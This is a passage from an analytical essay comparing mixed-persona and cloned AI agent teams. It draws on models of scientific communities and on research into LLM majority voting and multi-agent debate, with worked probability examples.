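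With the rule repaired, Alexander and colleagues measured the two groups' progress separately. A hundred followers covered 23% of the hills on their own and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks' own coverage fell as the number of followers grew, from 19% alongside 100 followers to 12% alongside 400. So the mavericks had not inspired the followers to cover more ground, and the whole benefit of the mixture came from the mavericks' own exploring.

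The repairs also changed which rule was best. After 200 rounds, 100 controls, who ignored their colleagues, had covered 67% of the hills. The figure was 37% for 100 mavericks, who avoided their colleagues, and 23% for 100 followers, who copied them.

Alexander and colleagues then designed a uniform community that found the summits even faster. Under its rule, borrowed from models of flocking birds, each scientist moves away from any colleague who comes too close. A hundred of these scientists found both summits in a median of 37 rounds, compared with 54 for the mavericks. They had extra help, because in each round on a hill they had a 1.5% chance of guessing the way to the top. Still, the result shows that identical members can spread out if they all follow a rule based on one another's positions. An AI team could do something similar by giving clones a list of the approaches already taken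 and instructing them to choose another.

A landscape with two smooth hills is also unusually easy to search. Alexander and colleagues tried a rougher one, in which a scientist accepts or rejects each of N propositions, and the value of each choice depends on K of the others. When those values were random, copying every improvement that a colleague found made almost no difference. With 96 propositions, each depending on eight others, the average final score was 0.70 with copying and 0.68 without. A change that helps one scientist may work only alongside that scientist's other beliefs. When the values followed a regular pattern, copying cut the average search from about 995 steps to 253. Nobody knows in advance what kind of landscape a real problem has.

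Johanna Thoma (2015) rebuilt the model to see whether the original intuition could be saved. Her explorers look for approaches unlike anything others are doing. Her extractors look for approaches similar to existing work but, unlike Weisberg and Muldoon's followers, never duplicate it. In this model a mixture can do better than either type alone, provided that scientists can move to fairly distant approaches and know something about work unlike their own. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, also extended the landscape model and found that diversity and learning from others helped only when the problem was difficult enough.

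These results leave a reasonable case for mixing bold and cautious members, but it depends on what the cautious members do. A cautious member who refines a colleague's approach is far more useful than one who repeats it.

### How a community loses a better method

In the landscape models, trying an approach once reveals its true value. Real studies are noisy, so a good method can look bad by chance. This is a serious problem mainly if people then stop testing the method.

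Zollman (2007) studied this using two economists' model. An old method is known to work half the time. A new method is either somewhat better or somewhat worse, and nobody knows which. Each scientist has an estimate of the probability that the new method is better. In every round, those who put it above 50% use the new method and the rest use the old one. Then they all update their estimates using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

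Suppose the new method works either 60% or 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, s successes in n trials multiply the odds that it is the better method by

(0.6 / 0.4)^(2s − n) = 1.5^(2s − n).

Four successes in ten multiply the odds by 1.5⁻² = 0.44. A scientist who began 60% sure of the new method (odds of 1.5) is now 40% sure (odds of 0.67) and goes back to the old method, as does anyone who began between 50% and 69% sure. Five successes would have left their beliefs unchanged.

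If the new method really does work 60% of the time, the chance of four or fewer successes in ten trials is

Σ (k = 0 to 4) C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10 − k) = 0.166.

If everybody reads the same ten-trial study, the community drops a better method about 17% of the time, even though every member has reasoned correctly. It also never finds out, because using the old method produces no evidence about the new one.

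There are several ways to guard against this. The table gives the results after one round for three scientists who, except where stated, each begin 60% sure of the new method. The middle column applies if the new method works 60% of the time, and the last column if it works 40%.

| What the three scientists do | All drop a better method | At least one keeps a worse method |
|---|---|---|
| All read one study of ten trials | 17% | 37% |
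| Each runs ten trials, and they pool all thirty | 10% | 18% |
| Each runs ten trials and sees only those | 0.5% | 75% |
| They pool thirty trials, but one began 90% sure of the new method | 2% | 42% |

Limiting communication almost eliminates the risk of losing the better method, because all three scientists would have to be unlucky at once. Including a stubborn member also reduces the risk a lot, since it takes much worse results to change that person's mind. But both approaches make it more likely that somebody will go on using an inferior method, which in medicine means that patients receive the worse treatment. Only collecting more evidence reduces both kinds of mistake.

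The stubborn member in this example is an enthusiast. A stubborn sceptic who began only 10% sure that the new method was better would not test it until colleagues' results were very good, so could not keep it from being abandoned after poor early results. If the new method were actually worse, the sceptic would be right sooner than the others but would not help show that it was worse.

### Diversity that ends

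Zollman's 2010 version of the model makes both methods uncertain and lets stubbornness vary continuously. A scientist's opinion of a method starts with two numbers, α and β, which act like imaginary past successes and failures. After s real successes in n trials, the scientist expects the method to work with probability

(α + s) / (α + β + n).

Someone who starts with α = 3 and β = 2 expects a success rate of 60%, and four successes in ten trials reduce this to 47%. With α = 300 and β = 200, the starting estimate is the same, but those results reduce it only to 59.6%.

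With small starting numbers, communities in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better method more often than communities in which everyone saw all the results. With very large starting numbers, the fully connected communities did better, because stubborn scientists needed all the evidence they could get. Stubborn scientists who saw few results often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. A community needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough for each method to get a fair trial and then ends.

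The lecture notes describe Zollman's motivating example, the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. The idea dates from the nineteenth century, and some doctors successfully treated ulcers with antibiotics in the 1950s. In 1954 Palmer looked for bacteria in the stomachs of about a thousand patients and found none, because his technique did not reveal the relevant kind. Most researchers then gave up on the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, for which they won a Nobel Prize in 2005. If a few defenders of the bacterial theory had been more stubborn, or if Palmer's result had spread more slowly, somebody might have found the mistake earlier. But one case chosen in hindsight is weak evidence for stubbornness in general, because many researchers have stubbornly defended false theories and nobody gives them as examples.

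### How often the problem arises

In Zollman's 2007 model, scientists faced a very hard problem, since one method succeeded 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with a wide range of values in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They compared a ring, in which each scientist hears from two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone.

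With ten scientists running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank as the community grew. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, scientists in the complete network chose the better method in 99.1% of runs and those in the ring did so in every run, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. Limited communication noticeably helped only small groups that collected little data at a time and compared nearly equal methods. It slowed other groups down without a noticeable benefit.

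Small teams of AI agents that compare two training methods on a few noisy runs may well fall into the range where hiding data helps. But Rosenstock and colleagues think that hiding data is a poor remedy for a shortage of it. They suggest that the community could instead set a minimum amount of evidence for abandoning a method, or include members who are stubborn or who keep exploring both options. They also examined a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which every scientist sometimes tries the option that looks worse. When the scientists did this 35% of the time, the complete network did better than the ring, although this advantage, too, faded on easier problems. A designer could give every clone in a team the same instruction to explore, so this remedy doesn't require different temperaments.

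Whether stubbornness helps also depends on its kind. Rosenstock and colleagues cite work by Holman and Bruner on biased members who only try to persuade the others. In those communities more communication was better, presumably because it gave the honest members more evidence to resist with. An enthusiast prompted to keep testing a hypothesis is quite different from one prompted to persuade.

Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare ways to keep real scientists pursuing several options. They warn that the mechanisms that create diversity can also do harm by preventing a community from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. Some of the mechanisms are also impractical or unethical, and a university is unlikely to hire people for their dogmatism or forbid them to read journals. Wu and O'Connor prefer using funding bodies to coordinate research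 topics, requiring companies to share their research, and promoting work by scholars whom others tend to ignore. Most of the ethical obstacles disappear with AI agents, since a designer can isolate them for a day and then let them talk. Coordination is also much easier because the designer decides what every agent works on.

### Does diversity beat ability?

The best-known mathematical argument for mixed groups is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. It compares two groups that are much like a mixed team and a team of clones.

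A problem has a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and a single best solution x*. A problem solver is a function φ that takes a starting point x and returns the solution φ(x) at which that solver gets stuck. It never returns anything worse than it was given, and it can't improve on its own result. A group works as a relay, in which one member goes as far as it can and another continues from there, until nobody can improve on the current solution. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

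- Difficulty: no solver reaches x* from every starting point.
- Diversity: for every solution other than x*, at least one solver can improve on it.
- Uniqueness: one type of solver has the best average performance.

Suppose a pool of solvers is drawn at random from the available types, with repeats allowed. By the theorem, a random group will outperform a group of the pool's best individuals if the group size is suitable and the pool is large enough.

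Suppose there are four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 10, 20, 30 and 40. Solver P moves from a or b to c and gets stuck there. Solver Q is stuck at a and b but can move from c to d. If all four starting points are equally likely, P averages 32.5 and Q averages 27.5. Two copies of P still average 32.5, because the second gets stuck in the same place as the first. P and Q together always reach d, so they average 40.

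The proof works the same way. In a big enough pool, there are enough copies of the best type to fill every place in the high-ability group, so its members are all identical. A big enough random group will almost certainly contain every type. By the diversity assumption, someone in it can then improve on any solution short of the best one, so the group can't get stuck.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found an error in the theorem's original statement. If two solutions have equal values, one member can move from the first to the second while another moves back, and the group never finishes. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this. Her more serious objection was that the corrected theorem is trivial, because its assumptions nearly amount to its conclusion. She also criticised the accompanying simulation, in which solvers searched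 a ring of random numbers using different sets of step sizes. She argued that the random groups succeeded because of randomness, and that the simulation did not show that diversity was the cause.

Daniel Singer defended the original interpretation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). He argued that Hong and Page used random selection to form the groups, but that the groups do well because their members get stuck in different places. This answers the objection about randomness fairly well, but it doesn't make the result general. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reran the simulation on less random landscapes, where neighbouring solutions had similar values, and found that the advantage of diverse groups depended on how random the landscape was. On a completely random landscape, success on one problem is a poor guide to success on the next, but where there is some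 structure to learn, expertise carries over and a group of the best performers can outperform a diverse one.

Thompson is right that the theorem adds little to its assumptions. It is still useful as a list of what must be true for a mixed team to beat clones of its best member, but it gives no reason to think that a particular team meets those conditions.

### What a team of prompts would have to satisfy

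The diversity assumption is the hardest to meet for a team built from one language model. A sceptic and an enthusiast would have to get stuck on different wrong answers, and each would have to be able to improve on the other's. If they share the model's errors, they are like P and Q in the example above arguing in different styles while both think that c is the best solution. A designer can test for this by giving one agent's final answer to the other, measuring how often the other improves it, and comparing that with how often a clone of the first agent does.

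Hong and Page also assume that everyone can tell without error whether a new solution is better. This is roughly true when the solution is a program with thorough tests or a proof that a computer can check. It is much less true for a hypothesis about a disease, where a later member of the relay may replace a good answer with a bad one. Sceptical members who reject correct answers and enthusiastic members who accept wrong ones break this assumption equally.

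Zollman's argument depends on the members' choices determining what evidence the team collects. When agents choose which experiments to run, a stubborn one can keep testing a promising method after the others give up on it. But if three agents analyse the same finished drug trial, they have all the data even if they give up on the drug, so stubbornness would only make them slower to accept the results.

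The stubborn agent must also hold its position when its colleagues disagree and give it up when the evidence is strong enough. The simulated scientists do both because an equation governs their beliefs. A prompt that tells an agent to be hard to convince doesn't specify how many failed experiments should convince it, so the agent could give in after one or never. A designer who wants Zollman's kind of stubbornness might do better to write a threshold into the instructions, such as forty trials before anyone abandons a method.

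## Copies of one model that vote or debate

The simplest rival to a mixed team is a set of clones that answer separately and then vote.

### What a vote adds

Suppose three members each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

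So the vote raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. Five such members would reach 83.7%, and nine would reach 90.1%. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that accuracy keeps rising towards certainty as the group grows, if each member is right more than half the time. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

Clones break the assumption of independence because the same questions are hard for all of them. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on three quarters of the questions, but only a 10% chance on the rest, where it has a misconception. Its average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of three is now right only 73.6% of the time, and adding more clones can't raise that above 75%. On the hard questions, a vote among three clones lowers accuracy from 10% to 2.8%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves more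 generally that, as the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

The error correlation, r, is 0 when members' mistakes are independent and 1 when they always fail together. In the example above it is 0.57. If n members have the same accuracy p, and every pair has correlation r, the variance of the share of correct votes is

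p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n,

as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives by adding up the variances and covariances. With independent votes it would be p(1 − p)/n. The n correlated votes are therefore worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Five votes with r = 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding members can never bring the total above 1/r, which is 1.7 here, a ceiling that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out for panels of AI judges.

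This figure describes how much the vote share varies, and it does not directly give the accuracy of the majority. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) has an exact formula for three members, on the assumption that the chance of a correct answer varies between questions according to a beta distribution:

p × (p + r(1 − p)) × (3 − 2p + r(2p − 1)) / (1 + r).

With p = 0.7 and r = 0.6, this comes to 70.8%, so almost all the gain from voting is lost. Five members reach 71.1% on the same assumption. The model with the misconception did somewhat better at nearly the same correlation, so r alone doesn't determine how much a vote will improve accuracy.

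### How often models fail together

Repeated answers from one model can be highly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge, ten times per item, whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the reference answer. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. On the set of items where half the answers were right and half were wrong, correlations between a model's repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones.

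Voting can even lower a model's score. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), three runs of Gemini that voted on questions about videos scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for an ordinary single call. The runs misread the videos in the same ways, such as by counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots.

Agreement among copies of one model is also weak evidence that they are right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites work by Ding, who drew 50 answers to each question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed.

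Using different models should help, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the other (13% expected by chance). Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

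This agreement rate differs from r, which measures whether two models fail on the same questions. Both affect a vote. If four of nine members are right, the right answer can still win when the other five scatter over three wrong options, but it loses when those five agree. On a test of Colombian law, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one it was.

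In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r directly for nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.2 independent votes. Together they scored 72.0%, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Kohli counted any departure from the majority of 100 human annotators as an error, so some errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but how much the annotators disagreed about a sentence explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall from nine independent voters.

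Correlations are higher on other tasks. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 among five models that looked for encryption in software packages, which made them worth 1.6 independent votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, for people as well as models, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

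Most of these models are well behind those of December 2026. If the pattern Kim and colleagues found still holds, newer models will make more similar errors, since they are more accurate.

One possible remedy is to give each copy a different method, such as trying small cases first or working backwards from the answer. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) rejects this for competition mathematics and concludes that the accuracy of a single attempt matters much more than variety among attempts.

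### Letting the clones debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Yilun Du and colleagues, 2023) proposed the standard debate procedure. In each round, every copy of the model receives its own answer and the others', and is told to use the others' as advice in revising its own. After the last round, the final answer is chosen by vote.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) also counted the votes of five copies before the copies had read one another's answers, to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the vote. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

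| Model | One answer | Vote among five, no debate | Five agents, two rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

The vote scored higher even though the debate produced three times as many answers. But for Qwen, the whole difference comes from a set of 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads by about 2.5 points without the arithmetic questions. In a smaller test with three copies of GPT-4, the two methods scored within two points of each other on all four benchmarks.

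The way answers are scored can change whether debate or voting does better. Choi and Li's team scored Qwen's answers to school mathematics problems using Du's method of finding the final answer in each response, and debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they required agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the early gains credited to debate may therefore have come from agents writing answers that were easier for the scoring program to find.

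### Why belief stays level on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each agent holds imaginary votes for each possible answer, much as Zollman's scientists hold imaginary successes and failures. An agent with 6 votes for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 6/10. Formally, the votes are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. In each round, an agent adds one vote for every answer it reads, including its own.

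In an example with three copies of one model, each copy starts with 6 votes for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one. Each copy then reads all three answers and adds one vote for each, so it ends the round with 13 votes.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 53.8% |
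| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 46.2% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 60%, which is where the clones began.

The general proof needs a symmetry condition: an agent's belief in the right answer, p, must equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. Clones that all read one another meet this condition, since they start with the same votes and add the same ones. If an agent has A votes in total, pA of them are for the right answer. It reads n answers, of which it can expect np to be right. Its expected new belief is

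(pA + np) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A single debate may go well or badly, but over many debates the improvements and setbacks cancel out.

A vote after the debate can be less accurate than a vote before it, even if belief stays level. In the example, a majority of the three clones is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.6% afterwards, because the same answers have swayed all three. If the clones had started with only 0.6 and 0.4 votes, which would have made them much easier to sway, the figure after the exchange would have been below 63%.

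Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds of debate to check the prediction, and described the results as essentially flat. That description fits Qwen2.5-7B on four of the seven benchmarks, where accuracy changed by about a point or less. On the other three, accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points on arithmetic and school mathematics, and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

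The tracking may also have begun too late. Average accuracy on arithmetic was 54% in round 1, but the same model scored 81% when it answered alone. The initial answers are round 0 in the paper's notation, so the biggest fall probably happened in the first exchange, before the flat part of the line. In a more direct test on formal logic, Choi and colleagues ran the next round five times from the same starting point, and average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points. The evidence roughly fits the theoretical model, but on some tasks these small language models did worse than it predicts.

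### Adding temperaments to the model

The martingale result concerns identical copies, but members of a mixed team may differ in both accuracy and stubbornness. The following inference is based on Choi and colleagues' model, but they do not report it.

Suppose all members read the same answers, and member i, who believes in the right answer with probability pᵢ, moves a fraction wᵢ of the way towards the group's average, p̄. In the model of imaginary votes, wᵢ = n/(Aᵢ + n), so a stubborn member is one who starts with many votes. The expected change in the group's average belief is

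(1/n) Σ wᵢ (p̄ − pᵢ) = −Cov(w, p),

where the covariance is positive if the more accurate members are also the more easily moved. Consider two members with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.5, and so an average of 0.65. If the accurate one moves a fifth of the way (w = 0.2) and the other moves three fifths (w = 0.6), their beliefs become 0.77 and 0.59, and the average rises to 0.68. With the two values of w swapped, the beliefs become 0.71 and 0.53, and the average falls to 0.62.

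Stubbornness therefore helps only when the stubborn members are right more often than the others. If everyone is equally accurate, or equally stubborn, the covariance between stubbornness and accuracy is zero and the average doesn't change. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that differ in their beliefs but have the same total number of votes.

A persona prompt that makes a sceptic stubborn doesn't make it accurate, and the sceptic's accuracy will depend on the claim. Suppose the sceptic's belief in the right answer is 0.8 when a claim is false and 0.5 when it is true, and the enthusiast's is the reverse. A stubborn sceptic then raises the team's average belief in the right answer by 3 points on false claims and lowers it by 3 points on true ones. The net gain is 1.2 points if 70% of the claims are false, and zero if half are.

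Debate would work better if members held firm on the questions they had answered correctly. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version of this, which requires the answer key, by fixing each member's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82.9% over the seven benchmarks, compared with 70.8% in ordinary debate and 76.9% for the vote. Part of that gain is artificial, since the rule also preserves lucky guesses. They also tested a rule that needs no answer key, which let members keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. The average was then 75.2%, still below the vote.

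The derivation assumes that members respond only to how many colleagues hold each answer. Real agents may respond to the arguments or conform for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

### When debate can beat a vote

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove that debate can beat a vote under different assumptions. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) summarise the model in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. Agents try to infer a hidden concept behind the question, and an answer can be stronger evidence for one concept than for another. If at least one of the initial answers fits the true concept better than any false one, and some further conditions hold, the debate's final answer is more likely to be right than a vote on the initial answers.

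Suppose two agents give flawed arguments for a wrong answer and one gives a sound argument for the right answer. In the model of Choi and colleagues, an agent reading them adds two votes for the wrong answer and one for the right one. In Hu's model, the reader could treat each flawed argument as favouring the wrong answer by 1.5 to 1, and the sound argument as favouring the right answer by 5 to 1. The odds on the right answer then rise by a factor of 5/1.5², or about 2.2, even though only one of the three agents gave it. The two theories differ mainly over whether agents can recognise a good argument. An agent that failed to find the sound argument may still recognise it, as people often do with proofs, but it may also share the misconception behind the flawed ones.

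Yoa and colleagues designed a system that uses debate only when it seems likely to help. A lead agent answers first and consults another agent only if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer indicate doubt. On 500 mathematics problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system scored 87.2%, compared with 86.4% for a vote among seven answers and 74.8% for ordinary debate. The difference of four problems between the system and the vote is too small to mean much, but the system used about a fifth as many tokens.

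Having agents report their confidence can also favour correct answers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' scores into account. They prove that expected belief in the right answer then rises if more confident answers are more often correct. In the terms of the previous derivation, each agent's stubbornness now varies with its chance of being right on the question.

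They also varied the first answers by drawing ten candidates and choosing the five that differed most. With Qwen, the chance that at least one agent started with the right answer rose from 79% to 91%. By their analysis, this improves only the starting point, and belief still stays level during the debate. Choosing for variety can also do harm. If eight of ten candidates are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, it leaves three right answers out of five, a drop from 80% to 60%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge in 57 subjects, both models scored about two points lower with the varied start alone than with the vote.

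With both changes, debate beat the vote by 0.2 to 7.1 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Some of this gain could come from the training, so Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to combine answers without rewarding accurate confidence. The agents rewarded for accurate confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, though often by less than a point. The methods don't use the same number of answers, since the varied start alone uses ten and the debate then adds more.

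*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to criticise what they read. A model received two of its own solutions to a mathematics problem, usually with different answers, and was rewarded if it then gave the right one. In the paper's version of the imaginary votes, an agent adds votes from its own critique as well as from its colleagues' answers. Suppose an agent has 10 votes, 6 of them for the right answer, and reads three answers. Its critique adds two more votes. On average 1.6 of these go to the right answer, compared with 1.2 if they were split according to its existing belief of 60%. Its expected belief therefore rises by (1.6 − 1.2)/(10 + 3 + 2), or 2.7 percentage points, to 62.7%. Later rounds add less because the agent already has more votes. The agents' answers also grow more alike, which weakens the final vote. This would explain why debates often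 improve for a round or two and then get worse.

The critique training improved Qwen3-8B-Base's scores, especially after debate. With ordinary reinforcement learning alone, a round of debate lowered the model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 54.2% in a vote among five copies to 53.6%. With the critique training added, debate raised the score from 56.7% to 61.6%.

However, that debate used ten answers, while the vote used five. If prompts and answers are equally long, the debate's agents read and wrote as many tokens as 20 single answers would require. A fair comparison would therefore be a vote among about 20 copies of the trained model. Its accuracy would probably lie between the 56.7% that five copies achieved and the 65.0% that Liu and colleagues report for votes among 32 copies on three of the benchmarks and four copies on the other. The debate's 61.6% falls within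 that range, so it is unclear whether the debate beat a vote that used the same number of tokens.

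## Debate teams with contrasting personas

In Choi and colleagues' model, debate among identical debaters does not change their average belief in the right answer. Debaters with different personas might do better, and early experiments suggested that they did.

### Opposed debaters and varied referees

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a debate among three copies of a model. The first states its view as the affirmative side. The second is prompted to disagree as the negative side, giving reasons and its own answer. The third acts as judge and ends the debate when it thinks the right answer has emerged, or after three rounds.

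One test of debate used 200 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, if Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and back down at 3, the tempting answer for her average speed is 2 metres per second, but the correct answer is 1.5. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 26.0% right alone, 29.5% in a vote among several of its answers, and 37.0% in a debate.

The debate beat the vote by 15 questions, but the vote may have been a weak baseline. The paper doesn't report how many answers each vote used, and it gives a temperature of zero for its experiments. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, repeated answers are nearly identical, so a vote among them adds very little.

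In a second task, Liang and colleagues had debaters translate ambiguous Chinese sentences and varied how much disagreement the prompt required. Some disagreement helped, but debaters who had to disagree on every point did not produce the best translations.

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the effect of the personas. Its agents were referees who discussed which of two chatbot answers was better, and they were scored on how often they agreed with the majority of three human annotators. The roles included a member of the general public, a psychologist, a scientist and a critic whose job was to question the others' judgement. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, two referees with different roles agreed with the humans on 60% of the questions. Two referees with the same role prompt scored 53.8%, the same as a single referee.

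The test had only 80 questions, so the difference is 48 against 43. These agents also ran at temperature zero, so the two clones hardly differed. The experiment suggests that some variety is better than almost none. Chan and colleagues did not include a vote among independent answers, so we can't tell whether varied roles are better than ordinary random sampling. With GPT-4, the discussion beat a single referee by only two questions.

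### Twenty-three models and fifty personas

Leonardo Ferreira, Gardenia Liu and Kaden Zheng made the missing comparison on a large scale in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They tested 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, in more than 5,500 runs. Four of their five tasks had 100 questions each: arithmetic expressions, school mathematics, academic questions from MMLU, and common-sense questions. In the fifth, the models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, and other models checked the claims against reference articles.

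In the basic debate, three agents answered over three rounds, giving nine answers. The baseline was therefore a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. This matches the number of answers, but the comparison still gives the debate an advantage because it used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

Ferreira and colleagues wrote 100 personas, half of them moderate (such as a "meticulous analyst") and half extreme. They used the moderate ones only for early calibration, so every persona team in their results uses extreme ones. These include a dread pirate captain, a pre-lingual infant and a Zen master who speaks only in non-sequiturs, koans and cryptic statements.

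To measure how different two personas were, they gave the model the sentence "You are" followed by the persona, and averaged the model's internal states at its final layer. This gives a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow, which they scaled to length 1. The similarity of two personas is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For three personas with pairwise similarities a, b and c, the diversity of the team is the determinant of the table of similarities:

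D = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c².

D is 0 for three identical personas and 1 for three at right angles. If all three similarities are 0.9, D is 0.028, and if they are all 0.5, D is 0.5. D is the square of the volume of a slanted box whose edges are the three personas' arrows. If two of the arrows coincide, the box is flat and D is 0, however different the third persona is.

Fifty personas can form 19,600 different trios. Ferreira and colleagues calculated D for all of them, separately for each model, and picked eleven trios to form a ladder. Step 0 is the trio with the lowest D, step 10 is the trio with the highest, and the other nine are spread through the ranking between them.

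### What the personas cost

The table shows scores averaged over the 23 models. The persona team is the most varied trio. For the biographies, the score is the share of checkable claims that were correct. The third column pools the claims from nine separate biographies because there is nothing to vote on.

| Task | One agent | Debate among three clones | Nine separate answers | Debate among three personas |
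|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% | 51.8% |

On the four tasks with fixed answers, the persona teams averaged 81.9%, compared with 84.4% for debating clones and 84.8% for the vote. They beat a single agent, the weakest baseline, by 1.5 points.

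The biography results are less certain. The persona teams' loss was significant when a Gemma model judged the claims, but disappeared when either of two OpenAI models judged them. Pooling the claims from nine separate biographies also explains part of their large lead, because it dilutes the effect of an unusually bad draft.

Technical faults nearly led to a different conclusion about debate in general. Some models write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning in each turn, and by the last round the transcript had filled all the space the server allowed. The agents then returned nothing, which the scoring program counted as a wrong answer. Debate among clones at first appeared to trail the vote by 1.8 points, but the gap fell to less than 0.1 once Ferreira and colleagues gave the models more space. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a limit on reasoning length made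 debate look better by cutting off the independent answers. Debate led by 3.2 points with the limit and trailed by 0.6 after the researchers raised it.

The near-identical trios at step 0 of the ladder did worse than the most varied trios, so the personas did not do harm by being too different. Compared with debating clones, the near-identical trios lost 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 on academic questions and 7.3 on common sense, while the most varied trios lost 2.7, 1.3 and 4.4.

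Ferreira and colleagues conclude that any persona hurts performance, and that varying the personas recovers part of the loss. They attribute the recovery to a lower correlation between members' errors. If so, the members' first answers should disagree more often as the personas diverge, but they did not. The average correlation between a trio's place on the ladder and first-round disagreement was −0.01.

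Moving up the ladder made the descriptions in the prompts more different, but it didn't make the agents disagree more about the answers. Whatever caused the recovery, the experiment didn't test what happens when a sceptic and an enthusiast reach different conclusions, which limits what we can learn from it about mixed teams.

### Does every persona use up capacity?

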